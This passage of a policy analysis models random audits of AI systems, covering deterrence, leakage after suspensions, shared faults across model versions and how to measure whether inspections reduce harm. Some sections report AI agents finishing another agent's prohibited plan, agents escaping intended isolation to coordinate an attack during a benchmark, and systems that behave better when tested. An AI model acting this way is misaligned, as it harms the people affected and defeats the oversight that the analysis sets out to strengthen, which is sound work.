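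If users can see the regulator's reputation and adopt AI only when the regulator enforces the rules, a regulator with low costs has a reason to enforce even when it catches nobody, because it gets a payoff of 4 when users adopt the product. Its reputation then partly replaces a binding commitment. This works only if users know how strict the regulator is and care about it, and probably few chatbot users do.

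Buscemi and colleagues then had language models play the three roles. Conditional trust promoted safe development and enforcement when GPT-4o played, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large. The results often differed from the game theory, which usually predicted trusting users, unsafe developers and lax regulators. Since the outcome depended on which model played, the simulations are poor evidence of what real companies would do.

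### Operators who are careless

All these models assume that operators know whether their systems are hazardous and compare the costs. Some of the employers that ignored New York's hiring law may have wrongly believed that it didn't apply to them, and an operator can run a faulty chatbot for months without noticing. A penalty can change the behaviour of operators like these only by giving them a reason to check.

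Getting operators to test for accidental faults takes a larger penalty than deterring deliberate violations. Suppose each quarterly update has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that lasts until the next update, and an internal test that would find it costs €4,000. If a fault has a 16% chance of being penalized and the penalty is €312,500, an operator that doesn't test expects to lose 5% × 16% × €312,500 = €2,500 a quarter. Skipping the test is cheaper, even though the same penalty is just enough to deter deliberate violations. Testing would pay for itself only if the penalty reached €500,000 or the test cost less than €2,500.

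Some operators won't make this calculation. Heyes also cites studies of how firms report their own conduct, which usually find some honest reporting even without enforcement. Some researchers argue that heavy coercion can weaken people's willingness to behave well voluntarily, and others argue that people are more likely to comply when those around them do. If so, a large fine for an honest mistake may reduce the goodwill that was helping the authority.

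The authority rarely knows which kind of operator it has flagged, but its inspectors can check whether the operator tested its system, kept its logs and repaired the fault promptly, or whether it served them a different version from the one customers used. The authority could reduce the fine for a first fault that the operator didn't know about and repairs at once, and keep the full penalty for concealment and for ignoring a suspension order. Reducing fines for unknown faults would give careless operators less reason to test, so the authority should offer the reduction only to those that had made a reasonable effort to check.

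## Estimating the risk left in untested systems

After one quarter of audits in the running example, about 450 of the 500 hazardous systems are still in use. They survive for different reasons, and each reason needs its own remedy. Extra inspections do nothing about a system that is missing from the list, and a better test does nothing about an operator that ignores orders. The mixture also changes as the programme gets older:

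| Why the system is still running | After one quarter | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never listed | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Listed but never drawn | 360 | 184 | 5 |
| Tested but missed every time | 18 | 40 | 9 |
| Flagged but still running | 22 | 56 | 28 |
| Total | 450 | 330 | 92 |

The later columns assume that no new hazardous systems appear, that suspended systems stay off, and that the outcome of each test and order doesn't depend on earlier ones. If the same 30% of operators ignored every order instead, the 28 in the last column would be about 131. In the first quarter, four fifths of the hazardous systems still running are ones the lottery didn't pick, so the authority gains most from testing a larger share of the list. After five years, more than half of those still running were never on the list, and most of the others belong to operators that have ignored at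 least one order. By then the authority would do more good by spending the money on finding unlisted systems and following up old orders.

### What the authority can work out from its own records

A real authority doesn't know that there are 500 hazardous systems, but it can estimate from its 72 correct flags that the sample contained about 90, of which the test missed about 18. If hazardous systems are equally common among the 7,200 listed systems that nobody inspected, about 360 of those are hazardous, give or take about 45. The authority gets the figure of 22 directly from follow-up checks on suspended systems.

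The risk from unlisted systems is harder to estimate because the lottery doesn't cover them. The authority needs to estimate how many there are and what share are hazardous. A search combined with complaints can supply a minimum count, and inspectors can estimate the hazardous share by testing the unlisted systems that the search found. If 10% of those failed instead of 5%, the 1,000 unlisted systems in the example would probably contain about 100 hazardous ones instead of 50.

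All of these figures depend on the test's sensitivity, which is itself an estimate. If the test catches 60% of hazardous systems, the same 72 flags mean that the sample contained 120 hazardous systems, of which the test missed 48. Another 480 are among the systems nobody inspected, so the estimate of undetected hazardous systems rises from 378 to 528.

A count of hazardous systems also doesn't show how much harm each one does. Suppose each unlisted hazardous system does five times as much harm as a listed one, perhaps because operators of more harmful systems have more reason to hide them. The 50 unlisted systems would then account for about 38% of the remaining harm instead of 11%, and one quarter's audits would remove 7% of all harm instead of 10%.

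The 18 missed systems misbehave on about one task in 15 but happened to do well when inspected. Inspectors also pass systems that misbehave too rarely to be caught in 100 tasks. A system that gives out dangerous instructions once in 100,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a 100-task test. If it handles a million requests a day, it gives them out about ten times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. For each request, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it refused on the first try. The riskiest requests in a small test follow a regular pattern, which they extended to predict the riskiest request in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological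 information were within a factor of ten of the true value. An inspector using this method would need either the probabilities that the model assigns to its words or enough time to repeat each request many times. The test requests would also have to resemble real ones, and the forecast would be too low for a system that behaves better when tested.

The number of reported incidents is not a direct measure of the risk that remains. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that it depends on how much people use the systems and how often they report problems, as well as on how dangerous the systems are. If reports double in a year, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, or twice as many people may be using them. Reports also arrive late. The public database that Abraham and colleagues used recorded incidents with self-driving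 cars an average of 170 days after they happened, which is nearly two rounds of audits.

### When users move to another system

Many people who lose a suspended system will look for a replacement, and the replacement may be just as bad. The leakage rate measures how much of the removed harm reappears in this way:

net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − leakage rate)

In the running example, one quarter's audits stop 10.1% of the hazardous systems. With a leakage rate of 0.3, the net reduction is 7.1%, as if the authority had stopped 35 systems instead of 50. If users move to something worse, the leakage rate can exceed 1, which means the suspension does more harm than good. Some people may still reach the suspended system through a VPN, as Kreitmeir and Raschky think some Italians did during the ChatGPT ban. The table's last category already covers them, so the authority shouldn't count them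 again as leakage.

Nobody seems to have measured a leakage rate for a suspended AI system. The best figures on where users go after a shutdown come from illegal online markets. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) tracks Bitcoin payments through 24 closures of markets that mostly sold drugs. Police had raided some of these markets, and the owners of others had run off with the money. Total trade recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, 85% of the users expected to return were trading on another market.

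Users who moved to another market after a closure had a median trade of about $3,900, against about $390 for those who stopped, so counting the users who stopped would overstate the closure's effect. On average, one market took 66% of the people who moved, and it was usually the market with the most trade. An AI authority could therefore test the largest similar services before it suspends a popular one.

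Police action against DDoS-for-hire sites has had less discouraging results, at least for a while. These sites sell attacks that knock a website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines the FBI's seizure of the web domains of the 48 largest services in December 2022, about half of those then operating. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. Worldwide attacks fell by 20–40% for six weeks at most. After the authorities seized 13 more domains in May 2023, all the sites returned and the number of attacks barely changed.

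If the returning sites had lost most of their visitors and attacks still recovered, many customers probably moved to other services. The leakage rate would then be well below 1 in the first weeks and close to 1 after two months. An AI authority that samples every quarter could therefore record a success that has disappeared by the next sample.

Evidence about AI itself is harder to interpret. In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake pornographic images of real people, closed after losing a key service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares posts about AI-made images on three other sites with a forecast based on those sites' other pornographic sections. After the two events, a section for fakes on one site received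 737 more posts a week than forecast, an AI category on another received 103 more, and a request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, received 3,294 more.

These increases are too large to come from MrDeepfakes users alone, because that site had collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Other causes, such as better tools and new users, must explain some of the growth, which on one site began in March, before either event. 4chan was also offline for part of April, and the study cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure. The study is good evidence that the closure and the law did not reduce activity on the three sites, but it can't be used to calculate a leakage rate.

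Software can move to other platforms, as users can. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation suggesting that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of tools for making deepfakes jumped on 4chan two months after Civitai removed these models, which may also be displacement. Companies sometimes pursue displaced users. After Character.AI barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit and smaller developers tried to attract them. An inspector would probably know less about those developers than about Character.AI.

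Leakage depends mainly on whether users want the feature that makes the system hazardous. Suppose a hospital loses its triage assistant and has a 60% chance of replacing it with a similar product, chosen without regard to safety. If 5% of those products are hazardous, the leakage rate is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. People who lose a nudification site will look for another one. If 85% of them succeed, as in the drug markets, the rate is 0.85. The programme-wide rate would be 0.3 if about a third of the suspended harm came from services like nudification sites. The authority should suspend the main competitors of such services at the same time, but it can usually act on faulty hospital software one system at a time.

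### When many systems share one fault

Suppose 400 of the 450 listed hazardous systems are copies of one faulty model version. In a quarter, inspectors would test about 80 of these copies and flag 64, and operators would switch off about 45. If the authority instead suspended the whole version and 70% of its operators obeyed, they would switch off 280 copies. Audits would also stop about 6 other hazardous systems, bringing the total to about 286 of the 500 hazardous systems, or 57%, compared with 10% without the suspension.

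That average assumes that many operators each decide whether to obey. If one company hosts all 400 copies, the same compliance rate means a 70% chance that all 400 stop and a 30% chance that none do.

The test can also succeed or fail on all copies together. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note that common model versions can make failures cluster, so calculations that treat failures as independent are only a baseline. For a fault in the shared model, a sensitivity of 0.8 might mean that the test has an 80% chance of detecting it in every copy and a 20% chance of detecting it in none. If the test missed the fault, inspectors would pass all 80 copies in the sample, and all 400 would keep running. A clean result for a popular version is therefore a good reason to repeat the test with a different method.

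The lottery already provides much of the evidence the authority needs before it acts against every copy of a popular version. If the version were sound, inspectors would mistakenly flag about 4 of the 80 copies, compared with 64 if every copy were faulty. The earlier threshold for stopping untested copies, a 30% chance that each is hazardous, corresponds to about 22 flags in 80.

For a version with only one or two copies in the sample, inspectors can run the model alone, without the operator's instructions or tools. If it fails in the same way, the finding probably applies to every copy whose operator hasn't added a safeguard against that failure. If it passes, the cause is more likely to be the operator's settings, and the order should cover only that operator's systems.

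Now suppose half of the 400 operators had installed a filter that blocks the fault. Inspectors would flag about 32 of the 40 unfiltered copies in the sample and 2 of the 40 filtered ones. An order against the whole version would stop about 140 hazardous copies and 140 sound ones. This would be unfair to the operators that had paid for the filter and would give others less reason to buy one. The authority could instead order every operator of the version to install the filter or stop. The 200 filtered copies could then keep running, and more of the other operators might obey because the filter costs them less than a shutdown.

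If an operator claims to have a different safeguard of its own, the severity of the fault should decide whether the operator can keep running while inspectors check the claim. It should stop if the fault could kill someone, but it can continue if the fault mostly causes minor problems, such as bad advice about printers.

### When agents pass a fault to each other

So far the number of hazardous systems has changed only when somebody added or removed one. But agents that read each other's messages and files may be able to make each other hazardous, so a system that passed an inspection on Monday could be hazardous by Friday.

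Wu and colleagues at Tencent describe this process in the language of epidemics. Their unit is one working session of an agent, and a session is rogue when the agent proposes or carries out a prohibited action. They call it accidental mutation when a session goes rogue without outside influence, for instance by looking for restricted answers instead of solving its task. Contagion occurs when another session receives the prohibited plan and follows it. Recovery, or self-correction, occurs when a rogue session returns to safe behaviour. The model doesn't change, because the fault is in the text the agent is working from. A recovered session can go rogue again.

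Mutations can be very rare and still happen often in a large population. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a rogue session, 10,000 agents that each make 100 decisions a day have a 63% chance of producing at least one that day. What happens next depends on the reproduction number, the average number of other sessions that one rogue session turns:

reproduction number = sessions it passes the plan to before it recovers × chance that each one follows the plan

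If a rogue session passes its plan to three others and each has a 50% chance of following it, the rogue session affects 1.5 others on average. Outbreaks die out when this number is below 1. Counting the first session, an outbreak affects an average of 2 sessions in total when the number is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.9. If the number is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to affect.

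Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents follow a bad plan. They built 20 simulated jobs, such as processing refunds or releasing software, each with a prohibited action available. Every agent did the jobs under three conditions: an ordinary task, a direct request to take the prohibited action, and an instruction to continue from the record of another agent that had inspected the system and was about to take that action.

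| Model | Harm on an ordinary task | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The two GLM models mostly refused direct requests but were much more likely to finish what another agent had started. The record of that agent's work had the most influence when it ended in a complete, pending action. When the researchers cut the record short, DeepSeek's model did no harm, but often because it ran out of time or never finished rather than because it chose the safe option.

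Each model did each job once per condition, so the figures are rough. A model with no failures in 20 ordinary tasks could still have a failure rate of almost 14%. The inherited records all came from one model that someone had altered to refuse less, and the experiment covered a single handover, so it doesn't show that a bad plan would spread from agent to agent unaided. Wu and colleagues separately tested whether agents that should be isolated could exchange information. With one common tool for running coding agents, two supposedly separate environments could read each other's data by default, and disabling the network connection stopped this.

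Agents have already spread a bad plan on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how one agent set up a shared message board and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and the same reason to cheat, so some might have misbehaved without the board, and contagion probably explains only part of the misbehavior.

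### How often inspectors would have to test

A simple model shows how fast audits would have to be. Suppose each rogue agent turns 0.3 others a day and has a 0.2 chance a day of recovering. These rates are invented, but they imply a reproduction number of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. In simulations, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that each assistant infected early in an outbreak infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others. If inspectors test a fraction a of all agents each day, the number of rogue agents grows at the daily rate:

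0.3 − 0.2 − a × s × k

Audits stop the outbreak only if they remove more than 0.1 of the rogue agents a day. With a sensitivity s of 0.8 and a compliance rate k of 0.7, s × k is 0.56, so the daily audit rate a has to exceed 0.1 / 0.56, or about 0.18. Inspectors would have to test each agent more often than about every 5.6 days. *Population-scale testing can suppress the spread of infectious disease* (2021) derives a similar threshold for random testing of people.

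The authority in the running example tests each listed system about once every 15 months. To reach the threshold, it would need to run about 1,600 tests a day on its 9,000 listed systems, instead of 1,800 a quarter, which only automatic testing could achieve. Audits at the present rate would make almost no difference. The number of rogue agents would double every week at first, and if recovered agents could go rogue again, about a third of all agents would eventually be rogue at any given time.

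These figures assume that every agent is on the list. Unlisted agents keep spreading the fault while inspectors work on the others, and the listed agents need more frequent tests to make up for it. If all agents mix equally, the outbreak shrinks only when:

L × 0.3 / (0.2 + a × s × k) + (1 − L) × 0.3 / 0.2 < 1

The left side is the average number of agents that each rogue agent turns, with listed and unlisted agents counted separately. The required interval between tests depends on the unlisted share and on how fast the fault spreads:

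| Share of agents not on the list | Reproduction number 1.3 | Reproduction number 1.5 | Reproduction number 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 days | 5.6 days | 2.5 days |
| 10% | 8.1 days | 4.8 days | 2.0 days |
| 30% | 5.7 days | 3.1 days | 0.9 days |
| 50% | 3.3 days | 1.4 days | Impossible |

In the last cell, each unlisted rogue agent turns more than one other agent rogue on average, even if inspectors catch every listed rogue agent at once. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the same happens when two thirds of agents are unlisted. Operators that never obey have a similar effect, because inspectors can flag their agents but cannot remove them. If 30% of operators always refuse, the 4.8 days in the table falls to about 3.6 days.

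*Decision-based interactive model to determine re-opening conditions of a large university campus*, a Belgian study of coronavirus screening, also found that reaching everyone is important. In its simulations, the reference case prevented 1,393 infections, and screening people twice a week prevented 2,874. Getting every student and member of staff to take part prevented 6,417, and doing both prevented 11,733.

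Real agents don't mix equally, so assuming they do can make an outbreak look easier or harder to control than it is. If unlisted agents deal mainly with each other, they can sustain their own outbreak and keep reinfecting the listed agents, however often inspectors test the listed ones. But a few agents may do most of the spreading. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Testing the best-connected agents far more often than the rest could then control an outbreak with many fewer tests.

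The model also overestimates how well the test works. In the running example, inspectors give a system 100 new tasks, but a rogue state exists in the session where it started or in the agent's saved memory, so an inspector who opens a new session may find the agent behaving well. If that lowered the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.1, inspectors would have to test every agent more than once a day. Reading the logs and memory of sessions already in progress would work better. Speed also matters after a flag. With these rates a rogue session lasts five days on average, so an order that takes five weeks, as the normal European procedure can, would usually arrive after the session had ended.

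Quarterly audits are better suited to checking features that last. Inspectors can place a harmless marker in one agent's environment and see whether it can be read from another's, as Wu and colleagues did. They can also give an agent an unfinished bad plan and see whether it carries on. An operator that fails can close the connection or make its agents ask for fresh permission before they finish another agent's work. If such repairs cut the rate of spread from 0.3 to 0.15 a day, below the recovery rate of 0.2, outbreaks would die out without further testing.

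## Measuring whether the programme reduces harm

An authority that inspects 1,800 systems a quarter knows how many it flagged and how many it stopped, but those counts don't show whether the inspections reduced harm, because nobody can see what the same systems would have done without them. Since the authority selects systems at random, it can compare them at no extra cost with the systems it didn't select, which show roughly what happens without an inspection.

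### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Suppose the authority writes to the operators of all 158 systems that fail the first test in a quarter and tests those systems again a month later. If every operator ignored the letter, about 62 systems would fail again and 96 would pass. Most of the 96 would be sound systems that had failed the first test by chance. The authority could still announce that 61% of the systems had improved, although nobody had changed anything.

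Levine's (2012) testimony to the US Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, describes the same problem in workplace safety. Injury rates usually fall soon after a spike, and a serious accident often brings inspectors, so inspections can seem to have caused a fall that would have happened anyway. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look less effective than they are, because inspectors tend to visit places with lasting safety problems. Members of a voluntary US safety programme have injury rates far below their industry's average, but this doesn't show that the programme reduces injuries, because firms need a below-average rate to join and stay in.

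A lottery selects 1,800 systems for audit and leaves out 7,200, so the two groups differ only by chance. In both groups, 5% of systems are hazardous at the start. Audits stop 56% of the hazardous systems they reach (0.8 × 0.7), so after one round about 2.2% of the selected systems are hazardous and still running, compared with 5% of the others.

The authority has to compare all the systems it drew for audit with all those it didn't. The drawn group has to include systems whose operators refused the inspectors, closed down or disobeyed an order. If the authority left out the refusals, it would be comparing cooperative operators with all operators, and the drawn group would look safer even if inspections did nothing.

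### Workplace inspections in California

The research behind Levine's testimony is probably the best-known study to use such a lottery. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), writing in *Science*, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 uninspected ones of similar size in the same industry and region. Injuries fell 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and their cost fell 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

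The effect came from changes at the inspected firms. Levine suggests that they may have fixed violations, learned from the inspector or become more alert to danger, but the data can't show which of these happened. The method also can't detect whether the threat of inspection made other workplaces safer. If it did, the comparison group improved too, and 9.4% is an underestimate.

The evidence against large losses from inspections is stronger for jobs than for sales. Employment at inspected firms grew 2.7% more than at the others, with an interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. For sales the estimate was 0.2%, but the interval ran from −8.4% to 8.8%, so a serious loss can't be ruled out. These figures also tell us little about the economic effect of suspending AI systems, because an inspection that ends in a repair is much less disruptive than an order to stop.

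Levine and colleagues counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that firms keep for the regulator, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's reasons for recording claims. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so an inspection can raise recorded injuries while real ones fall. After the federal agency OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

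Incident reports from AI operators would have the same defect as the logs. If audits cut the harm done by the drawn systems by 56% but also led their operators to report twice as large a share of it, reported harm would fall by only 12%.

Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that rates research, disagreed. The researchers had no copy of the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms, so they had to build a comparison group by matching. That group may have included firms that the lottery picked but inspectors never visited, a doubt the original list would have removed. CLEAR therefore classed the design as non-experimental and the evidence as moderate, though it thought the matching was good.

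### Effects on systems that nobody inspected

Comparing drawn and undrawn systems works only if inspecting one system doesn't affect the others, and in an AI programme it often will. If the prospect of audits led operators to repair 100 of the 500 hazardous systems in advance, as in the deterrence example in the opening section, the hazardous share would fall from 5% to 4% in both groups, and comparing them would not show any of that fall.

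Leakage instead makes the estimated gain too high. Suppose audits stop 50 hazardous systems, and 30% of the harm reappears in listed systems that the lottery left out. The true gain is equivalent to stopping 35 systems, but the authority would estimate about 54 because harm in the comparison group has risen.

To measure deterrence, the authority has to vary the risk of inspection. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, did this with 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. After the villages had received their funds, but before construction began, he told a random selection of them that government auditors would certainly come. The other villages kept the usual audit risk of about 4%.

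Measuring theft took more work than arranging the audits. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and asked suppliers about prices and villagers about the wages they had received. Olken calibrated the method on test roads where he knew nothing had been stolen, then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, 24% of the money was missing. Making an audit certain cut the missing share by about eight percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 28% to 20%.

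The villages knew about the audit before they spent the money, so most of the effect is probably deterrence. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials may have feared the embarrassment more than the courts.

Even when an audit was guaranteed, a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors mostly found faults in procedure and seldom found proof of theft, so guaranteeing an audit did not make up for a weak test. Officials' relatives also got more project jobs in the audited villages, which suggests that some officials switched to favouritism that the audits were less likely to expose. An AI operator could similarly fix the behaviours that are tested and neglect others.

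Olken also tried monitoring by villagers. Sending hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but it did not measurably reduce the total amount missing. It did reduce the amount missing from wages, probably because villagers had a personal reason to check their own pay and little reason to count loads of gravel. Complaints about AI may likewise work best for harms that users notice and suffer themselves.

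Olken assigned whole subdistricts to the audit group because an audit in one village might frighten officials in the next. An AI authority should likewise assign whole operators, since a company with systems in both groups would respond to its overall risk of inspection. The authority could announce a 30% inspection rate for operators that together run half the listed systems and a 10% rate for the rest, which keeps the total at 1,800 audits a quarter. With the penalty of €312,500 and the quarterly gain of €50,000 used earlier, violations stop being profitable at an inspection rate of 20%, so most operators in the first group would probably comply and most in the second would not.

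If the higher rate cut the hazardous share in its group from 5% to 2%, a single quarter's audits would probably reveal the difference. A cut to only 4% could still matter a great deal, but the authority would need about seven quarters to tell it from chance.

### Using the next draw as the measurement

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited their use of federal funds. The data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a research summary from the Brazilian university IDP. Because the lottery sometimes picked the same place again, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) could compare places that had been audited before with places being audited for the first time.

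A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of politicians' behaviour and concluded that most of the reduction came from a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election. This is also deterrence, but of people whom auditors had already visited. The effect is much smaller than Olken's, perhaps because knowing that an audit is coming next month frightens people more than remembering an old one. The two studies also measured corruption differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

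*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish tax experiment that measured the effects of past audits and threatened audits separately. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves. Past audits and letters each raised the income that people reported themselves. Neither changed the income that employers and banks had already reported to the agency, where there was almost no cheating. The letters worked by deterrence alone, while a past audit may also have taught people the rules. For AI, usage records sent directly from cloud providers to the authority could serve the same purpose as the employers' reports, and inspectors could then concentrate on what operators report about themselves.

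An AI authority can use the Brazilian method without running a separate experiment. By the fifth quarter, about 1,060 of the 1,800 sampled systems would have been inspected before and 740 would not. If inspectors count a suspended system that has stayed off as a pass and confirm flags with the longer second test, they would find about 17 failures in the first group (1.6%) and 31 in the second (4.2%). The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 percentage points, so one quarter's sample would be enough to show that earlier inspections had worked.

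The same test triggers the suspensions and measures their effect, so faults it never detects appear in neither figure. The authority should therefore also check part of each group by a different method, as it would when retesting systems that passed.

### Reading China's inspection results

On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security reported on its inspections of AI models and services that year. More than 60% of the firms inspected had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data, and more than 200 services had not followed the country's cybersecurity grading scheme. Global Times reports that at one leading developer, suppliers handled the training and qualifications of the people who labelled its data without the company's knowledge.

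The inspections don't show that 60% of all Chinese AI firms have training-data compliance problems. The fullest account, IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), doesn't give the number of firms inspected or explain how police chose them. It says the inspections covered filed and registered services, which leaves out firms that never registered. 联合早报's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* explains that many of those firms believe they are exempt because they build on a model that another company has filed.

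The law suggests that police did not draw the firms at random. Rules in force since 1 October give inspection priority to firms with past security incidents or with penalties for faults they have not corrected, according to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026). The ministry's earlier draft, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, also gave priority to services less than a year old. Most of the year's inspections probably took place before the new rules applied, so the rules are only a clue to how police chose the firms.

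Chinese police use lotteries elsewhere. Police in Nanyang, 南阳市公安局 (2021), planned to inspect a random 5% of the city's registered internet cafés and to choose the inspecting officers by lot.

How far the 60% could be from the rate among all firms depends on how much likelier police were to inspect a firm with problems:

| Chance of inspection for a firm with problems, compared with other firms | Share of all registered firms with problems, if 60% of those inspected have them |
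|---|---|
| Half as likely | 75% |
| Equally likely | 60% |
| Twice as likely | 43% |
| Three times as likely | 33% |
| Five times as likely | 23% |

The top row is possible if police mostly visited large, prominent companies with good compliance departments. Advance notice could also have made the figure too low. Hunton notes that police must give three working days' notice before testing how well a firm reviews content, and three days' notice before probing its systems remotely.

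The same table shows why a trend in such figures can mislead. Suppose a third of firms have problems and never improve. If police inspected suspicious firms one year and randomly chosen firms the next, the reported rate would fall from 60% to 33%.

A reader can work out the minimum share of registered services that ignored the grading scheme without knowing how police chose the firms. About 2,200 services were on the registers at the end of October. If these included all of the 200 or more services that ignored the scheme, at least 9% of registered services did so. The same calculation isn't possible for the training-data problems, because police gave a percentage without the number of firms it was based on.

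A large number of removals does not show whether a programme reduces harm. China's internet regulator removed more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of its 2026 campaign, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). The total includes websites, apps and agents that local authorities found through complaints, technical screening and routine monitoring. It could be high because the regulator is effective or because violations are very common, and it does not measure how much harm the products did. Problems with training data do not necessarily lead to harm either, since a company can be careless about who labels its data and still run a safe chatbot.

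### What changes when the inspected thing is software

The logic of the lottery applies equally to AI, and the finding that many organisations fix problems after an inspection probably does too, but the effects may differ in size and duration. A guard rail that a factory installs after an inspection stays in place for years, while an operator can undo an AI safeguard with next week's update. If a repaired system has a 10% chance each month of losing its repair, 28% of repairs survive a year and almost none survive five. The authority should measure the effect of an inspection every quarter and not assume that it lasts as long as it did in California.

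Copies of a model share faults, which creates a problem that the factories did not have. If inspectors find a fault in a few copies and the developer patches every copy, the systems drawn for inspection and those not drawn improve equally. Comparing the two groups then shows no effect, even though the patch may be the programme's most useful result that year. The authority can measure this effect by drawing whole model versions at random for early inspection and comparing them with versions inspected later. This denies nobody protection they would otherwise have had, because the authority can't inspect everything at once.

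Correlation between copies of the same version reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 9,000 systems run on 300 versions, with 30 copies each, and the correlation between copies of the same version is 0.2. Dividing 9,000 by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2 = 6.8 shows that the sample is equivalent to about 1,300 independent systems.

The workers' compensation system is the hardest part to replace, because nothing like it exists for AI harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures and misuse, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, worldwide and involving all kinds of AI. Abraham and colleagues found that it contained 75 incidents with self-driving cars over more than ten years, and none in 57% of the months. Self-driving cars are still the best case for measurement, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions, and the state has figures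 for the miles driven. For deepfake tools, the researchers had to estimate use from the number of GitHub stars the software had received.

Poor recording can hide a real success. Suppose only hazardous systems cause harm, and compare the drawn and undrawn groups one quarter after the audits:

| Recorded incidents per hazardous system in the quarter | Incidents among 7,200 undrawn systems | Expected among 1,800 drawn systems without audits | Expected among them after audits | Difference in standard errors |
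|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 90 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 9 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

The audits work equally well in every row, but in the last row the authority could not distinguish their effect from chance. The effect would be even harder to detect if systems that are sound also caused incidents, or if incidents came in clusters.

The authority can produce better data itself by scoring a sample of past conversations from both the systems selected in the random draw and those that weren't. Reading an unselected system's logs is a kind of inspection, and the authority has to act on any danger it finds. It should therefore collect logs from a period that has already ended, so that its response can't change the result it is measuring.

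### The records an AI programme needs

Most of these comparisons cannot be reconstructed later, so the authority has to keep the records from the first draw onwards, for undrawn systems as well as drawn ones.

| Record | Mistake that it prevents |
|---|---|
| The whole list on the day of each draw, with every system's chance of selection | Having to guess the comparison group, as in California |
| Every system drawn, including refusals, closures and replacements | Comparing cooperative operators with everybody |
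| Operator, model version and date of each update | Missing the effect of a patch that reaches both groups |
| Test tasks, scoring rules and pass mark in each round | Mistaking a stricter test for more dangerous systems |
| Date and scope of each order, and every later check that the system is off | Counting an order as a shutdown |
| Number of users or requests each quarter | Mistaking growth in use for growth in danger |
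| Harm recorded by hospitals, banks, courts or surveys | Mistaking fuller reporting by inspected operators for more harm |

Operators not selected in the random draw would have to report their updates and usage every quarter, which would burden firms that nobody suspects of anything. Automatic reporting from the hosting service would reduce that burden and be harder to falsify. Operators should also have to prove what they report. Chinese police told firms this year that a safety policy may count as evidence against them if they can't show they carried it out, and an authority could treat a missing update log the same way.

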